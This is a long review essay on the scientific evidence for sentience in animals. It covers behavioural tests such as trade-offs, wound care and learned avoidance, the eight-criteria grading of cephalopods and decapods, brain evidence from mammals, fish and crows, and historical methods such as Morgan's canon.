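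When both pairs of feeders held equally strong sugar, heating the first pair cut its share of feeding visits from half to 30 per cent. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. The strength of the sugar in the second pair affected their choices more when the first pair was hot, as a trade-off between sugar and heat predicts, but with 32 bees this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039). The bees also made fewer landings without feeding as they gained experience. They cannot judge the strength of the sugar without tasting it, so they must have learned which feeders to choose from colour or position. In a small follow-up, ten bees kept to the same pattern when the feeders were empty.

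The physiologist Michel Cabanac did much to develop the idea that trade-offs reveal feeling. He and a colleague made thirsty rats travel through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink, and varied both the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank more as either rose, and the increase was smooth enough that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination. Cabanac argued that pleasure and displeasure serve as a common currency that lets an animal compare things as different as cold and sugar.

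Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, point out that an animal can also make trade-offs without comparing its options on a common scale of pleasure and pain. Some parasitic wasps must balance laying more eggs in one patch of hosts against looking for another patch. They seem to follow a fixed rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts they have met. Evolution has built the trade-off into the rule, so the wasp need not feel that a patch is good or bad. Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce trade-offs, three of which involve no feeling at all. For instance, a bee could have learned its habits from an unconscious reward signal.

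Pain may not even help with making trade-offs. It distracts people from other tasks and makes them take more risks and prefer immediate rewards to later ones. Brown and Birch reply that pain could hamper careful deliberation and still drive a faster, older way of choosing. They think a trade-off is better evidence when the animal combines information from several senses or from memory, and when it seems to represent the things it is choosing between. Hermit crabs do some of this, judging a shell by its size, weight, fit and colour, partly from memory, and bees do some of it too. Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs in both groups are some evidence of feeling but far from conclusive.

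They also point out that experiments on masking and blindsight show which visual tasks people can do without conscious sight, but that it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can weigh harm against reward without consciously feeling either. Birch's facilitation hypothesis treats an ability as a marker of consciousness when conscious perception makes it easier, so we cannot yet tell whether these trade-offs qualify.

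### Caring for a wound

Rubbing or guarding an injury suggests that an animal knows where the damage is. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues (2022) tested whether this behaviour depends on a continuing signal from the wound. They sedated young pharaoh cuttlefish and injected one arm with 0.5 or 2 per cent acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Other animals received the acid with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and control groups received lidocaine alone, seawater or no injection. The researchers filmed each animal for ten minutes and measured how long it touched the injected spot with its other arms.

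Cuttlefish that had no injection never groomed in this way, and those injected with seawater or lidocaine alone did so very little. Acid produced much more grooming. Although the groups had only five or six animals each, every animal given the strong acid groomed for longer than any given the weak acid, and every animal given lidocaine with its acid groomed for less time than any given the same acid alone.

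The experiment shows that cuttlefish direct this behaviour at a particular place and adjust it to the strength of the stimulus. It is weaker evidence that they feel pain, because lidocaine blocks nerves at the site of the injection and would have stopped the grooming whether or not the signal from the arm caused an experience. A drug that acts on the brain would be more informative.

Lynne Sneddon's experiments on trout, published in 2003, used the painkiller morphine. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, describe how the trout received injections of either acid or harmless salt water in the lips. Fish injected with acid rocked from side to side and rubbed their lips, and morphine reduced both behaviours. These behaviours went beyond pulling away from the needle. Sceptics who think fish lack the brain structures needed for pain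 remain unconvinced.

Barr and Elwood repeated the basic design with shore crabs, injecting acid into one leg. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the tank floor, and some cast it off. Morphine altered several other behaviours, such as how much the crabs pressed against the sides of the tank, but it did not reduce their responses to the acid. Those responses may not have come from pain, or morphine may not relieve pain in crabs. Elwood (2021) reports in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* that prawns groomed a treated antenna less after a local anaesthetic, so some drugs can reduce crustaceans' responses to injury, at least when they act at the site of the injury.

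Drug tests for pain are hard to fail. If morphine works, it counts as evidence of pain, and if it doesn't, researchers can suppose that the animal's pain depends on other chemicals. This is reasonable, since crabs and mammals have evolved separately for more than half a billion years, but it means that a negative result with one drug is very weak evidence against pain.

Squid come closer to a clear negative result. Injured squid reacted more strongly to sights and touches for a long time afterwards, but they never groomed or guarded the wound, even though they could reach areas close to it. Recordings showed that the squid's damage-detecting nerves became more sensitive on both sides of the body after an injury, so the animal may have no precise signal about where the wound is. It may instead enter a general state of alertness, which would be useful because even small injuries make squid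 more likely to attract predators. These findings don't show whether that state feels like anything to the squid.

Researchers found evidence of self-protective behaviour in bees once they looked for it. In 2017, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* noted that there were no reports of bees persistently grooming an injured part of the body. In 2024, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues reported self-protective behaviour in a related species in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*.

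### Learned avoidance and pain relief

Many animals learn to avoid things that have hurt them. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, fruit flies can learn to avoid an odour after a single pairing with electric shocks, and can remember the association a day later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which pike avoided artificial lures for up to a year after being hooked once. But people can learn simple associations unconsciously, so this kind of learning is weak evidence of pain.

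Experiments on shore crabs show that the outcome can depend on details of the task. Given a choice of two dark shelters, one of which always brought shocks, crabs learned to switch to the safe one. In *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli*, Magee and Elwood (2016) let crabs reach only one shelter at a time, and the crabs entered both equally often. They got better at leaving the shock shelter, and no crab left the safe one. Magee and Elwood acknowledge that this improvement could be sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after a harmful stimulus.

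Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment went further by testing whether octopuses would avoid a place simply because they had been there while injured. She put pygmy octopuses, with bodies about 14 millimetres long, in a tank with two end chambers, one spotted and one striped, and recorded which they preferred. The next day she lightly sedated each animal, injected one arm with dilute acetic acid or salt water and, once it woke, shut it in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When the octopuses could choose again about five hours later, the eight given acid avoided that chamber, while the seven given salt water had not changed their preference.

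The octopuses were injected outside the chamber, so they associated it with the state they were in during their 20 minutes there, not just with the needle. Throughout that time, the acid group also groomed the injected spot with their beaks and removed a small patch of skin. In separate recordings from severed arms, acid caused more than 30 minutes of activity in the nerves leading to the brain, and lidocaine quickly stopped it.

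Crook then tested whether octopuses value relief. Crook gave some octopuses acid and others salt water before they spent time in the chamber they initially preferred, then gave all of them lidocaine before they spent time in the other one. The octopuses given acid came to prefer the chamber where they had felt the effects of lidocaine. Those given salt water did not, so octopuses do not seem to like lidocaine for its own sake.

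The second result is less certain because, as Schnell and colleagues note, no group received acid followed by a second injection of salt water. Such a group might have shown the same preference, since an octopus that avoids one chamber will spend more time in the other, whatever happened there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that octopuses avoid places associated with the effects of an injury, but less certain evidence that they seek relief.

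The only clear test of relief-seeking in honeybees was negative. In the 2017 study, injured bees could choose between sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. Bees that had lost part of a leg drank more of both than uninjured bees did, but they did not show a stronger preference for the morphine. As with the crabs, the bees may have had no pain to relieve, or morphine may not relieve it.

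### Eight criteria and a grading rule

Because each of these results has another explanation, researchers have looked for ways to judge them together. In 2021 Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence on cephalopods (octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses) and on decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps) for the British government. Crump and colleagues set out the method in the following year. It has eight criteria, the first four mostly about the nervous system and the rest about behaviour:

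1. The animal has nociceptors, the receptors that detect harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or its own brain chemicals change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they changed how it felt.
5. It weighs harm against reward flexibly enough to suggest a common measure of value.
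6. It protects an injured part of its body in flexible ways, such as guarding or rubbing it.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller, for example by taking it, preferring the place where it is available, or choosing it over food.

The reviewers grade their confidence that a group meets each criterion, from "no confidence" to "very high confidence", then count the criteria that reach high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong", three or four as "substantial" and two as "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". It counts as unlikely if good studies have shown that the other signs are absent, and as unknown otherwise.

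The table shows the 2022 results for decapods and the 2026 results for cephalopods, which come from the review's updated version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*.

| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 6 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 6 | Strong |
| Squid | 5 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
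| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, which include most farmed species | 1 | Unknown |

Under the 2022 rule, the five criteria that squid meet would count as strong evidence, so the reviews' labels are not entirely consistent. The reviewers describe the scheme as a rule of thumb and advise against treating every species as a separate case. Nobody has studied most mammals for signs of pain either, and scientists generalise to them from laboratory rats.

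A low grade in this system nearly always reflects a lack of research. In *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, the same team reports no clear evidence that any cephalopod or decapod group fails a criterion. Penaeid shrimps and nautiluses score badly because few people have studied them. In 2022, Crump and colleagues had low confidence that true crabs make trade-offs. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) then reported that shore crabs more readily risk another shock in a shelter when the light outside is bright. Researchers have not yet found evidence that any decapod meets the eighth criterion.

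A few low grades do follow negative results. Squid get low confidence for wound care after researchers watched injured squid and saw none. Nautiluses get the same grade even though hardly anyone has observed them, and a reader of the totals cannot tell the two cases apart.

High grades can also rest on indirect evidence. Crump and colleagues have high confidence that all decapods have nociceptors, largely because decapods have genes similar to those involved in nociception in other animals and because insects have nociceptors. Yet one experiment on crayfish antennae found no consistent response to strong acid or alkali, and another found a response to heat that might come from ordinary temperature sensors. Comstock (2022) objects that none of the studies they cite supports the high grade for penaeid shrimps, which met no other criterion.

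### Objections to the list

The reviewers chose their criteria when much of the evidence already existed, so they may have fitted the list to what crabs and octopuses were known to do. In *Animal sentience research*, their 2022 reply to commentators, Crump and colleagues say that the framework is meant to evaluate existing evidence, not to plan future research. However, the list revises one that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991, mainly with vertebrates in mind, and most of the changes to the behavioural criteria made them stricter. The newer cephalopod review tightened the learning criterion again, so that the simplest kind of conditioning no longer counts.

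Crump and colleagues also checked the list against easy cases. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. This check assumes that rats are conscious and anemones are not, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts either assumption. Nematode worms, which make simple trade-offs with only 302 neurons, are a harder case. A better safeguard is to fix the criteria before studying new animals. The 2024 results on trade-offs in shore crabs and wound care in bumblebees are more persuasive than older ones in this respect, because they came after the list.

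Even if the criteria were chosen in advance, all of these behaviours might still be unconscious. The criteria describe abilities that accompany pain in humans, but nobody has shown that humans need pain to exercise them. Meeting more criteria strengthens the case only if the criteria could mislead for different reasons. If a brain can process harm in a centralised and flexible way without feeling anything, the same unconscious system could produce trade-offs, wound care and learned avoidance together, and meeting six criteria would be little better evidence of pain than meeting two.

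In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch regard finding better ways to separate conscious from unconscious feeling as a research priority. Masking does this for vision, but researchers have no equally reliable way to give someone an unfelt pain. Until they do, a high score shows that an animal handles harm in much the way humans do when they are in pain. This is evidence that the animal feels pain, because pain is part of how humans handle harm, but how much it should move a sceptic depends on how plausible the unconscious alternative seemed beforehand.

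The 2021 review helped persuade the British government to extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to cephalopods and decapods. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) supports using a threshold of evidence for such decisions and suggests revisions that would reduce false positives.

### Play and positive feeling

The eight criteria concern pain because most existing studies do, but pleasure would be equally good evidence that an animal has experiences. In a 2025 essay in *Science*, the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo called on researchers to look beyond pain. Studies of pain usually have to hurt the animals, and they could miss consciousness in a species that has little capacity for pain but still sees or enjoys things.

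Play is the most familiar sign of enjoyment. Animals often play when they have nothing obvious to gain, possibly because they like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists examples beyond mammals and birds. Needlefish leap over floating sticks, stingrays bat balls around and compete to do so, and some cichlid fish repeatedly hit a thermometer that rights itself. Zebrafish sometimes swim in unusually tight, synchronised groups with less aggression than normal, apparently just for the sake of it. Many reptiles also play, or at least appear to.

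Researchers often say "play-like behaviour" to avoid assuming that the animal enjoys it. A cichlid may strike a thermometer because the thermometer moves like a rival, and it may keep striking because doing so triggers a reward signal that the fish does not feel. The same difficulty arises with pain, but fewer experiments have studied play, so there is less evidence against the alternative explanations.

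The absence of observed play is also unreliable evidence that an animal lacks conscious emotions. Cabanac thought that reptiles, birds and mammals had conscious emotions but amphibians did not, partly because nobody had observed amphibians playing. Researchers have since reported play-like behaviour in poison dart frogs, which also care for their young and remember the layout of their surroundings. Amphibians as a whole remain little studied.

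Researchers also test animals for something like a mood. People tend to expect better outcomes from an ambiguous situation when they are in a good mood than when they are in a bad one. Fish exploring a maze show a similar bias, behaving more optimistically after a surprising reward and more pessimistically after being briefly caught in a net. Bumblebees are also more willing to try an ambiguous option just after an unexpected drop of sugar solution.

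*Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a simpler explanation for the bees' behaviour than a good mood. An unexpected taste of sugar makes bees more eager to feed, so they accept less promising signs of food. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the sugar also changes how bees respond to things unrelated to food, since a mood should affect those responses and an appetite should not. A bias across every kind of choice would rule out appetite as the only explanation, though an unfelt state could still cause it.

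## Evidence from brains

An animal might guard a wound, avoid a place where it was hurt and weigh harm against reward without feeling anything, so researchers also look for evidence in the brain. One argument, from structure, is that an animal has the brain parts associated with consciousness in humans. Another, from activity, is that its neurons behave during some task as human neurons do when a person reports an experience. Both arguments depend on knowing which features of the human brain matter for consciousness, and scientists have only a rough account of those.

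### What mammals share

Part of that account comes from states in which people seem to lose consciousness altogether. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013) compares deep sleep, general anaesthesia, epileptic seizures and the vegetative state, in which a brain-damaged patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness. All of these disturb the frontal and parietal regions of the cortex, and most also disturb the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state, signals from frontal regions back to sensory ones also break down. A magnetic pulse through the skull produces a simple, uniform response in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In conscious people the response lasts longer, is more complicated and spreads across much of the cortex.

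Seth, Baars and Edelman (2005), in *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, used findings of this kind to argue for consciousness in animals. Waking human brains show fast, low-amplitude activity that spreads widely through the thalamus and cortex and changes with what the person is doing. Other mammals' brains show the same kind of activity. Seth and colleagues concluded that consciousness is probably a major biological adaptation in mammals, and they listed more than a dozen further properties of human consciousness to look for in other species.

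Brain anatomy also supports the view that mammals are conscious. All mammals have a layered cortex connected to a thalamus, and they share areas that many researchers think are important for human feeling, such as the anterior cingulate cortex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a small minority of current theories make consciousness depend on the parts of the prefrontal cortex that are especially enlarged in primates. Researchers with very different theories can therefore agree that healthy adult mammals are conscious, although the encyclopedia says "consensus" would be too strong a word.

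Brain rhythms are weaker evidence than the anatomy. Fast, low-amplitude activity shows that a rat is awake, but inferring experience from wakefulness relies on the two going together in humans. Fast oscillations in the gamma range accompany attention, but they are an unreliable sign of consciousness because, according to *Illuminating consciousness*, they can persist under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep. The same review finds no single brain region that is both necessary and sufficient for waking consciousness. Damage to the brainstem usually causes coma, for instance, but people can lose consciousness with the brainstem intact.

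Not knowing which brain part matters for consciousness does little to weaken the case for mammals. A mouse has a brainstem, a thalamus and a cortex, so it has a version of nearly every part that any theory links to consciousness. The question becomes pressing for animals that have only some of these parts.

### Fish without a cortex

In 2015 the neuroscientist Brian Key argued that fish cannot feel pain or fear because they have no cerebral cortex and nothing that corresponds to one. James Rose had made the same argument in 2002. Its premises are that humans need the cortex to feel pain and that no part of a fish's brain could do the same job.

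Key can support the first premise with a lot of evidence from brain damage. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* lists areas of the human cortex whose loss removes a particular kind of experience. Damage to one area removes the conscious perception of motion, damage to another removes colour, and damage to the underside of the brain towards the back removes shape. Higher-order theories of consciousness also support Key's position. Their supporters think that a mental state is conscious only when the brain represents itself as being in that state, and they usually locate this ability in the cortex.

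The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker rejects the first premise. In 2007 he argued that consciousness depends on mechanisms in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, which all vertebrates have. Animals without a working cortex can still use deeper structures to turn towards things, feed and move their eyes. According to *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, Merker thinks that consciousness is possible without a neocortex even in humans, and that in an intact brain the content of what we see and hear may be located in the thalamus. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held a similar view of emotion. He argued for decades that mammals have seven basic emotions, including fear, rage and play, with specialised circuits in the midbrain. He thought these emotions are felt without help from "a higher cognitive apparatus".

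The evidence from brain damage is compatible with Merker's view. An injury that stops someone from consciously seeing colour or motion still leaves them with other kinds of experience. Key would need a different kind of evidence to show that the cortex is needed for any experience at all.

But Merker's evidence has a similar gap. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* (2025), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects that Merker shows only that animals without a cortex are awake and responsive, which nobody doubts. A rat without a cortex might respond to what it senses without being conscious of any of it, much as blindsight patients respond to things they say they can't see. Such rats also do very badly at complicated spatial tasks and easily get trapped on platforms.

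A separate objection to the second premise is that another part of a fish's brain might do what the cortex does in ours (multiple realization). Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main developers of global workspace theory, has written that it would not surprise him if many birds and fish had evolved a conscious workspace like that of mammals. Others regard particular brain features as hallmarks of consciousness and have argued in detail that fish have them.

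Key's argument therefore depends on the claim that consciousness requires a cortex, which researchers dispute even for humans. The older "triune brain" theory may have made this claim seem better supported than it is. In that theory, a primitive reptilian core handled reflexes and survival, and a cortex added later made emotion and flexible thought possible. Neuroscientists now generally reject it.

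### A different layout in birds

Birds are a good test of whether an animal needs a mammal's cortex, because they learn, remember and solve problems well without one. Their pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, is organised differently. Anatomists used to describe it as uniform clusters of cells, without the layers and columns of the cortex.

In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues corrected this description. According to *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025), the team used polarised light to map the direction of individual nerve fibres and traced connections between cells. In the areas that process sight and sound, they found fibres crossing at right angles, arranged in layers and columns, with the same small circuit repeated throughout. These areas of the bird brain are therefore organised much like a cortex.

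The areas of a bird's brain that combine information are not layered. The most important is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which does similar work to the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Although NCL neurons form a cluster without layers, in crows they hold colours and locations in working memory, and *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* reports that their activity reflects what the bird is attending to.

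Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that layers are useful mainly for sensory processing. Signals from the eye arrive arranged like the image on the retina, and a stack of sheets lets the brain analyse edges, brightness and colour at each point while keeping that arrangement. They think consciousness may depend more on how the brain's areas are connected than on layers. A wiring map of the pigeon forebrain shows a few hubs, including the NCL, with dense connections to one another and to many specialised areas. The mammalian brain has a similar network, and according to global workspace theory, consciousness requires one.

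Nieder (2021) concludes from this that vertebrates do not need a mammalian cortex to be conscious. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, is more cautious, because birds have something like a cortex in their sensory areas. Some theorists think that experience arises from feedback loops within sensory areas. If they are right, birds are not evidence that consciousness can exist without a cortex-like structure. Nieder's conclusion also requires evidence that birds are conscious, which he had tried to find by recording from the brains of crows.

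### Two crows and a faint square

In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) adapted for crows a method that others had used with monkeys. They trained two hand-raised carrion crows to indicate whether a grey square had appeared on a dark screen. In *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, Wagener and Nieder later reanalysed the data and described the procedure in detail.

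The crow sat on a perch facing the screen and started each trial by holding its head still in front of it. After a short wait, the square appeared for 300 milliseconds on half of the trials, and on the other half the screen stayed black. A delay of 2.5 seconds followed. Then a red or blue square appeared, and its colour told the crow how to answer:

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| The grey square had appeared | Nod | Keep still |
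| The grey square had not appeared | Keep still | Nod |

Correct answers earned food. The researchers varied the brightness of the grey square and adjusted the two faintest levels to each crow so that it would answer "yes" about half of the time. The crows detected the brightest squares almost every time. At the faintest levels, the same square sometimes led to a "yes" and sometimes to a "no", as in the human experiments that compare seen and unseen stimuli.

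Because of the colour cue, the crow could not know during the delay whether it would have to move, so neural activity in that period could not be preparation for a particular movement. If a nod had always meant "yes", neurons active before a "yes" might simply have been preparing the nod.

While the crows worked, electrodes recorded 480 neurons in the NCL, 174 in one bird and 306 in the other. Of these, 262 fired differently when the crow correctly reported a bright square than when it correctly reported none. The researchers then looked for neurons whose firing differed between "yes" and "no" answers in the trials with faint squares. Of the 155 neurons active while the grey square was on the screen or just afterwards, 21 showed this difference. Of the 165 active during the delay, 47 did. At the statistical threshold they used, chance alone would have produced about eight in each case.

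The signal in any one neuron was modest. Given a "yes" trial and a "no" trial with equally faint squares, someone guessing which was which from the firing of one of the 47 neurons would be right about 65 per cent of the time on average. Some of that accuracy is guaranteed, because the researchers chose the neurons for telling these trials apart. The trials on which a crow wrongly answered "yes" to a blank screen are a fairer check, since they played no part in the choice. The firing on those trials tended to resemble the firing when the crow had detected a square, but someone using it to tell them from correct "no" answers would be right only about 55 per cent of the time.

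Early in a trial, the activity mostly reflected how bright the square was, and later it mostly reflected the answer the crow was going to give. Nieder and colleagues compare this with primates, in which early responses also follow the stimulus and later ones follow what the animal reports. Supporters of global workspace theory would expect such a sequence, with local processing first and broadcasting later.

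In the University of Tübingen's press release, the team said the cells remained silent when the crows did not perceive a stimulus. In a later analysis, however, Wagener and Nieder found that 19 of the 47 neurons fired more before a "yes" and 28 fired more before a "no". They take this to mean that the crow's brain actively represents the absence of the square, perhaps because the crows had to report absence to earn a reward.

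The 2020 paper presents these results as "an empirical marker of avian consciousness". Nieder went further in the press release and said that cells at higher levels of the crow's brain "produce subjective experiences".

### Report or trained decision

Gutfreund accepts the recordings but rejects that conclusion. He thinks the crows made a perceptual decision, settling on "square" or "no square" and acting on it, rather than reporting an experience. Neuroscientists have studied many animals making such decisions, in which the same evidence can lead to either choice. Other teams have found neurons whose activity follows the choice in these tasks, without claiming to have found consciousness. Gutfreund praises the colour cue for separating the decision from the movement, but thinks it still isolates only a decision.

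He adds that Nieder's reasoning would make every active animal conscious, since every animal makes choices and its nervous system must represent them somehow. This goes too far, because a crow has to hold its decision for 2.5 seconds and then apply whichever rule the cue calls for, which many animals probably could not do. The experiment rules out a simple link between a stimulus and a movement, but not a flexible decision made without experiencing the square. The human studies of blindsight dealt with this problem by giving patients a separate key to report whether they had seen anything. The crows had no such key, so their judgement about the square and any report of their own experience were the same response.

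Crump and Birch raise a related doubt about the crows' training. One bird needed 26,000 trials and the other 41,000. After that much practice, the answer might be a trained response to information that the crow processes unconsciously. Keeping still on cue resembles the way people hold back a movement after a masked stop signal. The crows' task is harder, and its delay is like the gap in trace conditioning, which counts somewhat in Nieder's favour, but Crump and Birch do not think that is enough to make the answer a report.

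The faint squares partly address the signal-strength objection, because a crow could answer "yes" on one trial and "no" on another to exactly the same display. But neurons are noisy, so the same square may have produced a stronger response in the brain on some trials than on others, and a brain with no experiences could base its decision on that difference.

Even if the crows did consciously see the square, the 47 neurons might not be the ones that produce the experience. Attention comes before experience and may help to cause it, while working memory and planning a response come afterwards and draw on it. The activity of neurons involved in any of these processes would also match the crow's answer. Human research has the same problem. In a binocular rivalry study by Stefan Frässle and colleagues, people's frontal brain activity depended on whether they had to report which picture they were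 seeing. The researchers interpreted this activity as reflecting reporting rather than seeing.

This matters for the crows because the NCL is the bird's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, whose role in producing experience is still disputed. Maldarelli and Güntürkün show how supporters of each theory could explain the same recordings. Supporters of global workspace theory would take NCL activity as a sign of awareness. Those who think experience arises from loops within the sensory areas would expect the crow's experience to begin there, with the NCL adding the ability to remember and report it. Supporters of integrated information theory would regard the recordings as task-related activity and would want to measure how complex the brain's response to a pulse is in waking, sleeping and anaesthetised birds. Researchers have done this in rodents but not yet in birds.

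### Why neural data need behaviour

Crump and Birch conclude that there is no "neural shortcut" to evidence of conscious perception in animals. To find brain activity that goes with conscious seeing, an experimenter must first separate the trials in which the animal consciously saw the stimulus from those in which it did not. With humans, the experimenter can use their reports, but with animals the experimenter has to use some other behaviour. The neural results are therefore only as strong as the reasons for treating that behaviour as a sign of consciousness. Something in the brain must cause the crow's nod, but finding it does not show whether the crow nodded because it had an experience.

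They illustrate this by imagining an experiment that collects crows' reports through the more demanding tasks they recommend. The birds' behaviour would then be better evidence that they consciously see. Recording from the NCL as well would show which part of the brain produces that behaviour, but would not strengthen the case for consciousness.

Neural evidence can still change how researchers interpret behaviour. Two species might give similar reports by different mechanisms, and comparing them could show which mechanisms such reports require. If some animals could report what they perceived without global broadcasting in the brain, that would be evidence against global workspace theory. Behavioural results can also change how researchers interpret neural evidence. If a later experiment showed that masked squares could prompt the crows' nods, it would undermine the interpretation of the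 2020 recordings. Crump and Birch therefore want neural and behavioural researchers to test each other's assumptions.

Their conclusion applies less directly to the argument from structure, because identifying a mouse's cortex and thalamus doesn't require treating its behavior as a report. That argument takes its evidence about consciousness from people and extends it to other animals by similarity, so it becomes weaker as their brains become less like ours. For crows, both arguments depend on a disputed assumption. The argument from structure assumes that the differences between bird and mammal brains do not matter, and the argument from reports assumes that a nod can be a report.

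### Threat responses and felt fear

Research on fear gives a further reason to be careful about which behaviours researchers rely on. When a rat is in danger, its heart rate and blood pressure rise and it freezes or runs away. LeDoux argues that fear does not make the rat freeze, even though people in danger often feel afraid. On his account, the threat activates two different sets of circuits in parallel, one that controls the bodily and behavioural responses and one that produces the feeling. In humans, researchers can tell the two apart because people can say what they feel.

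Panksepp and LeDoux disagree about what deep circuits contribute to emotion. Panksepp thought that activity in these circuits was enough for an animal to feel fear. LeDoux thinks that the circuits operate unconsciously and that the feeling also needs the cortex. He writes that "mounting evidence" supports this separation between the circuits' activity and the feeling, but all four works he cites for it there are his own, and researchers in Panksepp's tradition would not accept his interpretation.

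LeDoux argues that freezing in rats does not depend on feeling fear and so cannot show that they feel it, though he does not claim that they feel none. He extends this argument to pain, and says that instinctive responses to an injury are unsuitable as signs of experience, even when a local anaesthetic reduces them. If he is right, much of the evidence from wound care is weaker. He considers behaviour that depends on cognition a better guide, and calls Birch's search for abilities linked to consciousness promising, but adds that much cognition is unconscious too.

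A behaviour can still be a marker of experience without being caused by it. If freezing and felt fear usually occur together in humans because the same threat triggers both circuits, then freezing in an animal with both circuits is some evidence that it feels afraid. Given LeDoux's finding, this inference depends on whether the animal has the circuit for felt fear. That is a question of anatomy, and LeDoux has a proposal about it too.

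### Three kinds of consciousness

The psychologist Endel Tulving divided human consciousness into three kinds and linked each to a kind of memory. LeDoux builds on this by connecting each kind of consciousness to a part of the brain and asking which other animals have that part.

| Kind | What it is | Related memory | Brain areas | Who has the areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic | An unspoken sense of oneself and the world at this moment | Procedural memory, such as skills and habits | Medial prefrontal cortex and the region of the hippocampus | All mammals |
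| Noetic | Explicit awareness of objects, events, facts and concepts | Memory for facts and concepts | Lateral prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| Autonoetic | Awareness of oneself as existing over time | Memory of events in one's own life | Lateral frontal pole | Great apes, including humans |

Anoetic consciousness is the least familiar of the three kinds. LeDoux compares it to a gut feeling, or to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. It has no explicit content, but it makes a person's other experiences feel familiar and feel like their own. It matters most for the question of which animals are conscious, because a rat with only anoetic consciousness would still have experiences, even if it could not think about its past or itself.

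Under this proposal, different mammals may have different experiences, and consciousness is not all-or-nothing. But LeDoux acknowledges that the proposal is speculative. Having the right brain areas shows that an animal has the unconscious processing that comes just before experience in humans. He describes this as reaching the border of consciousness, and says nobody can know for certain whether a given animal crosses it.

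The first row of the table is the least secure, and the case for most mammals depends on it. Few researchers have studied how the brain produces anoetic consciousness, even in humans. Panksepp and the psychologist Marie Vandekerckhove proposed that circuits below the cortex are sufficient for it. LeDoux thinks that areas on the inner side of the cortex must represent the activity of those circuits again. If Panksepp and Vandekerckhove are right, the scheme would allow for anoetic consciousness well beyond mammals, since other vertebrates have similar deep brain structures.

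LeDoux does not extend the scheme beyond mammals. He argues that comparisons with humans become less reliable as species become more distantly related, and that researchers cannot appeal to parallel evolution because, unlike with body parts, there are no physical traits to compare. The bird pallium may be a counterexample, since its hubs and their connections are physical traits that anatomists have compared in detail with those of mammals. That comparison cannot show that crows have experiences, but it could help researchers apply LeDoux's method to birds, provided that human research first establishes which connections matter.

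## Evidence from evolution

Researchers who compare an animal's behaviour or brain with a human's need a reason to think that the likeness extends to experience. Shared ancestry can provide one, because related species often resemble each other through inheriting the same trait. The practice of inferring experience from resemblance is older than this justification, and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out the inference in an 1894 textbook.

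### From oneself to other animals

Psychologists begin by observing their own minds, but Morgan warned in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that conclusions drawn this way are limited by the observer's individuality. His method therefore had two further steps. Psychologists first assume that similar behaviour in other people has similar psychological causes. If they wince because something hurts, other people who wince are probably in pain too. They then extend this assumption to other species, so a dog's yelp probably has a cause like that of a human cry.

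Morgan thought that the second step led people to overestimate animals' minds. To correct for this, he added a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. For example, if a dog could have learned to open a gate through accident and repetition, they should not conclude that it understands latches.

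Many readers have mistaken the canon for a rule of simplicity, a misreading that began as early as 1899 according to *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*. Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that their minds are like ours, and he meant the canon to counter it. The psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn, whose textbook appeared in 1908, endorsed the canon but applied it only to the kind of experience an animal has. She thought researchers should avoid crediting an animal with complicated conscious states where simpler ones would do, but were free to think that it was conscious.

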